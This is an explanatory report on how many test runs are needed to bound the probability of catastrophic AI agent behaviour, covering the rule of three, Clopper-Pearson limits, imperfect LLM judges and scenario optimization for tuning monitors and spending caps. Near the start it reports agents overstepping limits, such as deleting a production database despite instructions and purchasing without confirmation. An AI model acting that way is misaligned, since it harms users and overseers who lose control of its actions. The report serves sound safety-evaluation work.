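# How many test runs are needed to bound rare catastrophic behavior of AI agents

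## Test runs, catastrophic events and statistical guarantees

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Before developers deploy an agent, an evaluation team can run it many times in a test environment and count the runs that end in disaster. The team can use that count to derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster in a later run. How low the limit can go depends on how many runs the team can do and on how it chose and conducted them.

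If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a catastrophe, the team can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a catastrophe on the next run is at most about one in 1,000, provided that run comes from the same source as the first 3,000. An agent that causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 runs would complete 3,000 clean runs only about 5% of the time, and an agent with a higher rate would do so even less often. The result does not show that the next run will be safe, because an agent that causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 runs would still complete 3,000 clean runs about three times in four.

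AI agents already cause damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In September 2026, the US Senate held a hearing on agent incidents. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, discussed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and how to anticipate others (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

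### Agents and rollouts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a language-model agent as a system that uses a base model to reason through problems, plan a course of action, use tools and execute tasks. The software around the model, known as a harness or scaffold, gives the model its task, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A clean test record therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness that was tested. If the developer swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool, the result is a different agent for statistical purposes, however small the change looks.

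A rollout, or run, is one complete episode of an agent on a task, scored at the end. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes it as a loop. At each step, the model receives everything that has happened and generates a response, which may contain reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment then returns a response, such as the output of a command, and the scaffold adds both responses to the context for the next step.

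Rollouts differ for several reasons. If the team draws tasks from a collection, the task varies. The environment may also vary, for example when a database holds different records or a website responds slowly. The model samples its words from a probability distribution, so it can write different text for the same task. Tools can return errors or time out. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) add two sources of variation on the tester's side, the scoring method and the evaluation software, with its rules for retries and timeouts.

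Setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it samples, to zero does not remove most of this variation in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. At temperature zero, one model still solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten passes through the set. They attribute the remaining randomness to the environment and to details of how computers run these models, such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the grouping of requests into batches. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and these small early differences grew into different strategies.

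An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, which *SaaS-Bench* interprets as a sign of a deterministic failure. Three runs are weak evidence for that, and weaker still for the claim that an agent never does something catastrophic, because a behavior that occurs in one run out of 500 will almost certainly not appear in three runs.

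### Defining the catastrophe before testing

To count catastrophes, a team needs to determine whether one occurred in each rollout. A violation is a rollout in which the defined catastrophic event occurs, and a clean record is a set of rollouts with no violations.

If a violation is defined as "the agent deletes production data that the task did not tell it to delete", the team still has to decide whether a deletion counts if the agent restores the data a minute later, and whether an attempt counts if a permission check blocks it. The team also has to decide where to look for violations. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For catastrophes, checking the outcome alone is probably not enough,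 because an agent can leak a customer's data without changing the database. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this is a good standard for defining a violation too.

Each rollout gets one verdict so that dependence between its steps does not affect the number of tests counted. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step of an agent's run builds on the context before it, which breaks the independence that standard statistical bounds need. An agent that misreads its instructions at step 4, for example, will act on the misreading at steps 5 to 50. So 3,000 rollouts of 50 steps each do not amount to 150,000 independent tests.

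Defining the catastrophic event before testing keeps testers from reclassifying bad runs afterward. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark as written, but found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the user. Anthropic's reading seems fair, but a safety team with the same freedom could decide that an alarming run was not really a catastrophe and restore its clean record. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a mathematical treatment of all-clean test records, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn that a tester who chooses the number of tests or the acceptance rule after seeing results must recalculate the error rate. The same applies to a tester who defines the event after seeing results. A team that finds its definition wrong halfway through can correct it and start again with fresh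 runs.

Harms vary in severity, but a yes-or-no event doesn't record how severe they are. Rabanser and colleagues grade violations as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A team can turn such a scale into a yes-or-no event by setting a threshold, for instance by counting every rollout with a high-severity violation. The count then depends on the grader. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model as the judge and list this among their limitations. If the judge misses some catastrophes, any limit the team computes covers only those the judge detects.

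### Two probabilities

The violation probability, V, is the chance that a new rollout from the stated distribution is a violation. The stated distribution is the mix of tasks, environments and conditions from which the team says it draws its runs. V is fixed but unknown. The tolerated risk, ε, is the upper limit on V that the team tries to certify, and the team sets it according to how much harm a violation would do. Such limits can be strict; for example, Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

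No finite number of runs can prove that V is below ε, because an agent whose V is above ε can still pass by chance. The team therefore has to report the chance of this alongside the limit. Suppose ε is 1% and the team certifies an agent if 100 runs contain no violation. An agent whose V is slightly above 1% would pass about 37% of the time. If the team requires 300 clean runs instead, the same agent would pass about 5% of the time. In both cases the team would announce that "the violation probability is at most 1%", and a reader who saw only that sentence could not tell how likely the test was to pass such an agent.

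The missing number is β, the allowed chance that the testing procedure certifies V ≤ ε when this is false. The confidence is 1 − β, so about 63% for the 100-run test and 95% for the 300-run test. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes such guarantees as two nested layers of probability. The inner layer concerns future rollouts, and ε limits how often they go badly. The outer layer concerns the test sample, which may be unrepresentative, and β limits how often that leads to a false claim. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) mentions the extreme case, in which a tester draws the same condition every time and learns almost nothing about the others.

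β is the maximum probability that an agent whose risk exceeds the limit will pass the test, which is different from the probability that a particular agent that passed is worse than the limit. If a laboratory puts 1,000 agents through the 300-run test, all with V just over 1%, about 50 will pass, and all 50 certificates will be false. The test will still have worked as designed, because it stopped 95% of the agents that it should stop. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a procedure valid if, whatever the true probabilities are, it certifies an agent whose risk exceeds the limit with at most the allowed error probability. The procedure may also return "unresolved". An agent that fails to earn a certificate may well be safe enough, but the team lacks the evidence to show it.

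A certificate, then, is a statement that V ≤ ε at confidence 1 − β, together with its assumptions.

### Independent and identically distributed runs

The main assumption is that the rollouts are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: each one is a fresh draw from the same distribution.

"Identically distributed" means that the same agent faces the same mix of tasks and conditions throughout. Tasks and results can differ from run to run, as long as their probabilities stay the same. If the company hosting the model updates it after run 1,200, those probabilities may change, and the team has pooled the records of two agents. The same problem arises if the team improves the instructions midway.

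Runs are independent when the result of one does not change the odds for another. To keep them independent, the team resets the environment and clears the agent's memory after each run, then draws a new task. A team that picks 30 tasks and runs each 100 times also has 3,000 rollouts, but all 100 runs of a task share whatever makes it dangerous or harmless. If dangerous tasks are rare, 30 draws can easily miss them.

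*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* calls i.i.d. assumptions untenable for language-model agents, partly because identical instructions can produce different plans each time. But variation alone does not violate the assumption. Successive throws of a die also give different numbers, and they are the textbook case of i.i.d. sampling. The assumption fails when the probabilities of outcomes change between runs or when runs influence each other, and a team can do a good deal to prevent both.

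The assumption must also hold for run 3,001. If the team tested the agent on coding tasks in a sealed environment, its certificate covers further coding tasks in that environment, but not a customer's live systems. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this link from test to deployment the "transport assumption" and note that the audit does not test it.

Guarantees of this type are "distribution-free", meaning they hold whatever the distribution of outcomes looks like. The team can therefore use them while knowing little about the agent, without a theory of why it fails or a model of what goes on inside it.

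### What decides the number of runs

The required number of rollouts, N, depends on the tolerated risk, the desired confidence, and how much the team tuned the agent on the runs offered as evidence.

The number of test runs, N, usually depends more on the tolerated risk, ε, than on the confidence parameter, β. N is roughly inversely proportional to ε. Campi and colleagues observe that β enters their formula only through a logarithm, so a designer can set it at one in ten billion without a large increase in N.

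Tuning an agent on its test runs weakens the evidence they provide. Suppose the team adjusts the largest payment the agent may make without approval, stopping when none of the N runs contains a violation. The clean record then partly reflects the adjustment. With more settings to adjust, it is easier to find a combination that happens to suit these N runs but fails on later ones. The simple formula that gives N for zero violations assumes that the team fixed every setting beforehand. If the team chose the settings using the test runs, the calculation has to account for that choice, and scenario optimization is a method for doing so.

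Scenario optimization comes from control engineering in the mid-2000s. Engineers wanted controllers that would work for every plausible value of a machine's uncertain properties, but this usually means satisfying infinitely many constraints, which is often too hard to compute. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, proposed sampling a finite number of conditions, picking the best design that satisfies all of them, and bounding the share of unsampled conditions in which it would fail. The tutorial by Campi and colleagues applies this method to a device that cancels noise in a system with uncertain parameters. They drew 5,206 versions of the system at random and chose the device's two settings to minimize the worst noise across them. With near certainty, the noise stays below that worst sampled level in at least 99% of the possible versions. For an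 agent, the sampled versions correspond to rollouts and the device's settings correspond to the agent's settings.

Researchers have since applied the method to systems that learn. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, apply it to simulated flights of a drone-racing policy, and *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with rollouts on many different tasks. Its use for language-model agents is recent and limited. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, come fairly close, but they tune a classifier that protects a language model from jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safeguards. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) covers agents, but its evidence from repeated trials is a count of how often a tool fails, without a scenario program.

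## Counting violations of one fixed agent

For the simplest certificate, the team fixes all of the agent's settings before the first run. It then runs the agent N times, counts the violations, and uses the count to calculate an upper bound on the violation probability.

### A record with no violations

Each run is clean with probability 1 − V. Since the runs are independent, the probability that all N are clean is (1 − V)^N. This falls as V rises, so among the agents that the test should stop, those with V just above ε have the best chance of slipping through. Even their chance is below (1 − ε)^N. If the team picks N large enough to bring (1 − ε)^N down to β, no agent with V above ε can pass more often than β allows. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

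N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1% and β = 5%, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 clean runs.

| Tolerated risk, ε | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

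*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the first four of the 95% figures for tests that try to provoke a model into harmful output. Going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more runs. If a run takes ten minutes, 100 copies of the agent running in parallel would finish 2,995 runs in about five hours, but 2,995,731 runs would take about seven months.

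For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so N is about 3/ε. If N runs produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is therefore about 3/N at 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", and its usual source is *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule in medical writing back to 1975 and notes that regulators require it for side effects that no trial patient has had.

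*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that caused death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 across the series.

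Short records are equally weak evidence of an agent's safety. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines a common rule that lets an agent act unattended once a person has approved ten of its actions without a problem. After ten clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 25.9%. The rule of three gives 30%, because it slightly overestimates the bound when N is small.

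### Records with one or more violations

A team that requires zero violations will reject many agents that are safe enough. An agent with V = 0.02%, a fifth of a 0.1% limit, passes the 2,995-run test only 55% of the time. The team can avoid some of these rejections by allowing one or two violations and doing more runs.

The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact method for this in 1934. Suppose the team sees k violations in N runs. For any candidate value of V, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing k or fewer violations. That probability falls as V rises, and the upper limit is the value of V at which it reaches β. With k = 0, the condition is (1 − V)^N = β, which is the formula above. For larger k, any statistics package can compute the limit. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing agents that a buyer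 cannot inspect, gives the limit as the 1 − β quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

If the team sees one violation in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on V at 95% confidence is 0.158%. At that value of V, the chance of no violations is 0.87% and the chance of exactly one is 4.13%, which add up to 5%. The table below gives the corresponding limits for zero and two violations. It also shows, for each number of violations allowed, how many runs the team would need to certify 0.1% and how often an agent with V = 0.02% would pass.

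| Violations, k | Upper limit on V after 3,000 runs | Runs needed to certify 0.1% | Chance that an agent with V = 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0998% | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.158% | 4,742 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.210% | 6,294 | 87% |

If a single violation in testing would keep the team from deploying the agent, the team has no use for the extra runs in the lower rows. In any case, it must choose the row before testing starts.

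Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove the same bound for simulated robots. They also show that a test that accepts a robot only when the bound is below the tolerated risk accepts an unsafe robot with probability at most β. They note that no method can improve on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit without adding a random draw.

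### Why the normal approximation fails

Introductory statistics courses teach a different upper limit, the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors. With p = k/N, that is p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/N). If the team observes no violations, p and the standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is zero no matter how many runs the team has done.

The formula also fails after a violation. For one violation in 3,000 runs, it gives a limit of 0.088%, which is lower than the exact limit for zero violations in 3,000 runs. A team using it to certify that V is below 0.1% would therefore accept an agent with zero or one violations. An agent with V just above 0.1% would pass this test about 20% of the time, so the team's confidence level is about 80% instead of 95%.

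The formula assumes that the count of violations follows a bell curve around its expected value. This works when a team expects dozens of violations, but here it expects about three, so the distribution is lopsided and cannot go below zero. The formula also estimates the spread from the count itself, so a count that is low by chance makes the result look more precise. GS and colleagues call intervals built this way unsafe for critical reliability guarantees. Vincent and colleagues add that several popular refinements, including the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, do not guarantee the stated confidence either.

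### Why better analysis cannot reduce the number

With plain i.i.d. outcomes, ruling out a one-in-1,000 event takes nearly 3,000 runs, and no statistical method can reduce that number.

Suppose one agent never commits a violation and another commits one with probability ε on each run. Over N independent runs, the safe agent always produces a clean record, and the risky agent produces one with probability (1 − ε)^N. No analysis can tell these clean records apart, so a procedure that always certifies the safe agent will certify the risky one with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. Keeping that probability at or below β takes at least ln β / ln(1 − ε) runs, which is the number the simple test requires.

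A team could use fewer runs only if it sometimes refused a certificate to an agent with a clean record. In the extreme case, it could skip testing and certify a random 5% of agents. This would meet the β = 5% limit on certifying an unsafe agent, but a perfect agent would also have only a 5% chance of getting a certificate.

*Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Birbil and Chi, 2026) proves a version of this for procedures that may err in both directions, each with probability up to δ. Such procedures need at least ln(1/(2δ)) / (2ε) samples, or about 1,151 for ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%. This figure is lower than 2,995 mainly because the proof uses some loose inequalities, but it also grows in inverse proportion to ε.

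The argument assumes that the clean runs of the two agents look the same. If the risky agent's transcripts contain near misses, such as destructive commands that a permission check blocked, the team has information that the count leaves out. But to use near misses to bound catastrophes, the team has to assume something about how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. According to Birbil and Chi, sampling methods can get around the barrier only by giving up i.i.d. sampling and steering the runs toward violations.

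### Violations that the judge misses

All of this assumes that the violations are counted correctly, but a language model often does the scoring. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the dominant method in agent safety benchmarks.

Suppose the judge catches a share s of violations and never raises a false alarm. It then flags a run with probability s × V. If no runs are flagged, the team can conclude that s × V ≤ ε, or V ≤ ε/s. If the judge catches half of all violations, a test meant to certify V ≤ 0.1% certifies only V ≤ 0.2%. To certify 0.1%, the team needs about 1/s times as many runs.

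*Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, compared a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash with a grading system that also ran fixed checks in code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system found, so its s was about 56%. With that judge, 2,995 unflagged runs certify a risk of at most 0.18%, and certifying 0.1% takes 5,391 runs. The 56% is uncertain because it comes from only 27 cases. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit on s is about 38%, which would raise the risk certified by 2,995 runs to 0.26%. This last bound combines two limits that can each be wrong 5% of the time, so its overall confidence is only 90%.

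The judge had the whole transcript, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. When *Claw-Eval* added the server logs, the judge still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The fixed checks did better because they compared the details of each tool call with a rule. This suggests that teams should use code to check for any catastrophe they can define as a particular action, such as deleting a production table.

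In the worst case, s is zero and the certificate is worthless. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, zero failures in 100 conversations would have supported an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. The judge behind the gate did record suspected bugs, in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But the gate responded only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. These were ordering errors rather than catastrophes, but a safety test could have the same missing connection. A team should therefore measure s for the whole pipeline, from the run to the final count.

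Measuring s requires known violations, and a nearly clean record contains hardly any. Checking a sample of the runs that the judge passed does not help much. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 security tasks that they could complete only by breaking a stated boundary. An expert reviewed 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, and confirmed 36 violations. All 36 were among the flagged runs, so the judge appeared to have caught every one.

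But finding no violations in 50 passed runs still leaves a possible violation rate of up to 5.8% among passed runs. The judge passed 882 runs in total, so it could have missed about 51 violations. The 331 flagged runs probably contained about 238 real violations, so s could be as low as 82%. For a catastrophe with a tolerated risk of 0.1%, an audit of 50 passed runs would be almost useless, because 5.8% is 58 times the limit.

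The alternative is to plant violations, for instance by editing faults into transcripts of correct runs, and count how many the judge catches. *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows how this count can mislead. A judge that saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34% to 76% of planted faults, depending on their type. These faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same as for the clean runs and it could not have detected any of them. It flagged the clean runs at the same rates. *trajectory-judge* therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the original clean runs from its flag rate on the faulty versions. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a team cannot check this directly for a catastrophe it has never seen.

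### False alarms

Some judges instead flag safe responses as unsafe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, compared a judge's verdicts with those of a human annotator. When the agents used their memory, the judge missed 2 of 177 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones.

False alarms can only add to the violation count, so they don't make a certificate unsafe, but with enough of them no agent can earn one. The *ScopeBench* judge wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the clean runs it reviewed. At that rate, it would raise about 285 false alarms in 3,000 runs of an agent that committed no violations.

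In principle, a team can correct for the judge's errors. If the judge flags a share s of violating runs and wrongly flags a share f of clean runs, its overall flag rate is q = sV + f(1 − V), where V is the true violation rate. Solving for V gives (q − f)/(s − f), the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Caldwell and colleagues used it to lower their estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.8 broke the boundary from 30.0% to 22.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together.

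The correction is reasonable when violations are common but impractical when they are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that certifying V below ε with an imperfect judge means certifying a flag rate below f + (s − f)ε. With f = 9.5%, s = 100% and ε = 0.1%, the team has to tell a flag rate of 9.50% from one of 9.59%. Even if it knew f exactly, it would need about 286,000 runs to give a perfect agent an even chance of passing. With an imperfect judge, the required number of runs grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. In practice the team would also have to estimate f to within a small fraction of a percentage point from human-labelled runs.

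Another weakness of Feng and colleagues' procedure at these rates is that it sets its pass mark with a normal approximation. The approximation does little harm at a tolerated failure rate of 25%, which they use in one of their main comparisons. But with a perfect judge and ε = 0.1%, an agent would pass after 2,703 runs without a failure, and an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% has a 6.7% chance of doing that, instead of the intended 5%.

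It is usually better for a person to review every flagged run, because most flags will be false if the event is rare, even with a very accurate judge. *The First Positive* (2022) describes a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of its positive results are correct. At the *ScopeBench* judge's false-alarm rate, a person would have to read about 285 transcripts from 3,000 runs, which is tedious but possible.

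Once the reviewer has cleared the false alarms, the limit is ε/s again, where s is now the share of violations that the judge flags and the reviewer confirms. If the judge flags 90% of violations and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, s is 81%, and the team needs about 3,700 runs without a confirmed violation to certify a limit of 0.1%.

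## Tuning an agent on its test runs: the scenario theorem

The certificates above apply to an agent whose settings the team fixed before the first run. But teams usually run the agent, look at what went wrong, change something and check whether the change would have helped, so the final record is clean partly because they kept adjusting the agent until it was.

Suppose a team prepares 20 variants of an agent, all with a violation probability just above 1%, and tests each on its own 299 runs. Each variant has about a 5% chance of a clean record, meaning no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is about 64%. If the team deploys that variant and reports only its record, the confidence level for the claim that its violation probability is at most 1% is about 36% instead of the intended 95%.

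When the team tunes a continuous setting, such as a spending limit, it is choosing among infinitely many variants. If the choice has a certain structure, the scenario theorem gives a finite number of test runs that is enough to account for this.

### The scenario program

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a run is a violation if the agent pays a fraudulent one. The company wants to cap the agent's spending in each run. If a payment would take the run's total above the cap, the software blocks the payment and ends the run. A higher cap lets the agent do more work.

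The team records N runs with the cap at its maximum of $10,000. For each run in which the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the team notes the total spent up to and including the first fraudulent payment. Any cap below that total would have blocked the payment. The team then sets the cap one cent below the smallest of these totals, which is the largest value that would have prevented fraud in every recorded run.

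This is a scenario program with one setting. The general form is:

minimize c·x subject to x ∈ X₁, x ∈ X₂, …, x ∈ X_N

Here x is the list of d continuous settings, and c·x, a weighted sum of those settings, measures the usefulness lost. X₁ is the set of all x for which the first run would have had no violations, X₂ is the same for the second run, and so on. For the spending cap, d is 1, and minimizing the lost usefulness means making the cap as high as possible.

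A program with more settings might tune a monitor that gives the agent points during a run, where the settings are the points for each dollar spent, record changed or e-mail sent. The monitor blocks the action that would bring the total to 100 and ends the run. Each recorded violation adds a linear constraint on the settings, because the points up to and including the harmful action must total at least 100. Subject to these constraints, the team minimizes the points an average run would collect, so that the monitor interrupts ordinary work as little as possible. If the monitor counts ten kinds of action, d is 10.

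The theorem again requires independent and identically distributed runs. Each set X must also be convex, meaning that if two choices of settings would both have kept a run clean, so would any mixture of them. The monitor satisfies this, since the average of two point schedules that would have stopped a harmful run would also have stopped it. Finally, the program must have exactly one solution. If several choices are equally good, the team needs a tie-breaking rule that it fixed beforehand, such as taking the solution closest to zero.

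The objective must not depend on the test runs either. The team should therefore take its "average run" from older logs.

d counts every variable the program chooses. The noise-cancelling device of Campi and colleagues has two settings, but their program also chooses an upper bound on the noise level, so they used d = 3 to calculate the 5,206 samples they needed.

### Support rollouts and the theorem

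A support rollout is a sampled run whose removal would change the chosen settings. For the spending cap, it is the run with the smallest total at the time of the fraud. If the team deleted that run, the cap would go up, but deleting any other run would change nothing. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) introduced the idea as a "support constraint".

A convex program with a solution has at most d support rollouts, no matter how many runs the team samples. With two settings (d = 2), we can picture each run as a line that cuts off part of a plane. The best remaining point is usually at a corner, and two lines are enough to form one.

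Without convexity, there can be more support rollouts than settings. Suppose that a spending cap and a cap on deleted records could each stop the same harm. The harm occurred at $1,000 and 300 deletions in one run, at $2,000 and 200 in another, and at $3,000 and 100 in a third. The caps can go up to $4,000 and 400 deletions, and the company values $1,000 of spending as much as 100 deletions. Removing any one of the three runs would allow a better pair of caps, so this program has three support rollouts but two settings.

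Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the settings chosen by a convex scenario program satisfy

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1

V is the tuned agent's violation probability. It is now random because the settings depend on which N runs the team drew. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that an event with chance ε occurs at most d − 1 times in N tries. If N is large enough that this probability is at most β, the team can certify V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β.

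For d = 1, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for a fixed agent with a clean record. So the team can tune one spending cap on 2,995 runs and still certify, at 95% confidence, that the risk is at most 0.1%. This works because the violation probability rises with the cap, so there is a level above which it exceeds ε. The team sets the cap above that level only if none of its N runs contained a fraud that would have forced the cap lower, and the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^N.

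Tuning does reduce the agent's usefulness here. A fixed agent fails its test if a violation occurs, whereas the tuned agent always gets a cap and a certificate, though the cap may be so low that the agent can hardly pay anything.

In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) use the one-setting case to test simulated robots. They score each run and set a limit at the most extreme score recorded. To check the method, they drew 5,000 samples at a time from known distributions, for which the formula gives at least 99.3% confidence at ε = 0.1%. The limit held in all 360 trials, which covered several risk levels.

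### Why the bound holds

A symmetry argument is enough to bound the average of V. Suppose the team sets aside one of N + 1 runs and tunes on the other N. If the tuned settings fail on the run set aside, adding that run to the program would change the solution, so it is a support rollout of the program with all N + 1 runs. That program has at most d support rollouts, and each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to be the one set aside. The chance that the next run is a violation, averaged over all the samples the team might have drawn, is therefore at most d/(N + 1).

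For ten settings tuned on 2,995 runs, this comes to 0.33%, more than three times the 0.1% bound for a fixed agent with the same clean record.

To derive the full distribution of V, Campi and Garatti start with problems they call fully supported, which always have exactly d support rollouts. Let α be the violation probability of the settings we get by tuning on any d of the N runs alone. These d runs are the support rollouts of the full program exactly when the settings also produce no violation on the other N − d runs, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(N − d). Exactly one of the C(N, d) possible choices of d runs is the set of support rollouts, and each choice is equally likely to be that set. The average of (1 − α)^(N − d) must therefore equal 1/C(N, d) for every N ≥ d.

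The only distribution of α that satisfies all of these equations gives α ≤ a a probability of a^d. This distribution doesn't depend on the agent, the tasks or the kind of harm. Adding up the cases in which α exceeds ε and the other N − d runs are clean then gives the binomial sum.

For fully supported problems, the theorem therefore holds with equality. *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) expresses the sum as the tail of a Beta distribution, which here has parameters d and N − d + 1 and mean d/(N + 1).

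Some programs can have fewer than d support rollouts. For these, Campi and Garatti expand the solution from a point into a ball until the ball touches d constraints, then apply the same argument to the ball. The ball violates a constraint at least as often as its centre does, so the sum is still an upper limit.

They illustrate the difference with 1,650 random points in a plane. Three numbers describe the strip of smallest vertical width that contains all the points, and three of the points always determine it, so the chance that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is exactly the value of the sum, about one in 100,000. Three numbers also describe the smallest circle around the points, but sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine it, so for the circle one in 100,000 is only an upper limit.

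Most agent programs are probably more like the circle. If a team tunes ten settings and only three of its runs contain a violation, at most three runs can be support rollouts. The theorem's bound is still based on all ten settings, but later bounds can use the observed number of support rollouts instead.

### What each setting costs

The table gives the number of runs needed to certify ε = 0.1% at 95% confidence when the tuned settings would have prevented every recorded violation.

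| Tuned settings, d | Runs needed | Violations allowed for a fixed agent with the same number of runs | Runs under the simpler condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 0 | 7,992 |
| 2 | 4,742 | 1 | 9,992 |
| 3 | 6,294 | 2 | 11,992 |
| 5 | 9,151 | 4 | 15,992 |
| 10 | 15,702 | 9 | 25,992 |
| 20 | 27,875 | 19 | 45,992 |
| 100 | 116,989 | 99 | 205,992 |

At ten minutes a run and 100 runs in parallel, the team could tune ten settings in 26 hours and 100 settings in about eight days.

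Ignoring d is a serious mistake. If a team tunes ten settings (d = 10) on 2,995 runs and claims a limit of 0.1%, the theorem allows up to a 99.9% chance that the claim is false. At 95% confidence, those runs support a limit of 0.52%.

The third column comes from comparing the theorem with the Clopper-Pearson limit for a fixed agent. Both use the same binomial sum, but the theorem has d − 1 where the limit has k, the number of violations. An agent with d tuned settings and no violations therefore gets the same ε as a fixed agent with d − 1 violations in the same number of runs. For example, a team that tunes ten settings on 15,702 runs and ends with no violations gets the same bound as a team that observes nine violations in 15,702 runs of a fixed agent.

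The last column uses a simpler condition that Campi and colleagues derive from the sum:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

This condition is easy to compute by hand, and it shows that N grows linearly with d. But it requires 2.7 times as many runs as necessary for one setting and 1.8 times as many for 100. Smith and colleagues use it for their drone-racing policy, where one of the programs has a single unknown, the largest deviation between two simulated flights. At β = 0.001, which they mention as a typical choice, the condition requires 15.8/ε runs for that program, while the exact sum requires only 6.9/ε.

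There is little reason to accept this when each run is expensive. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) defines the required N as the smallest value for which the sum is at most β, and a spreadsheet can find it.

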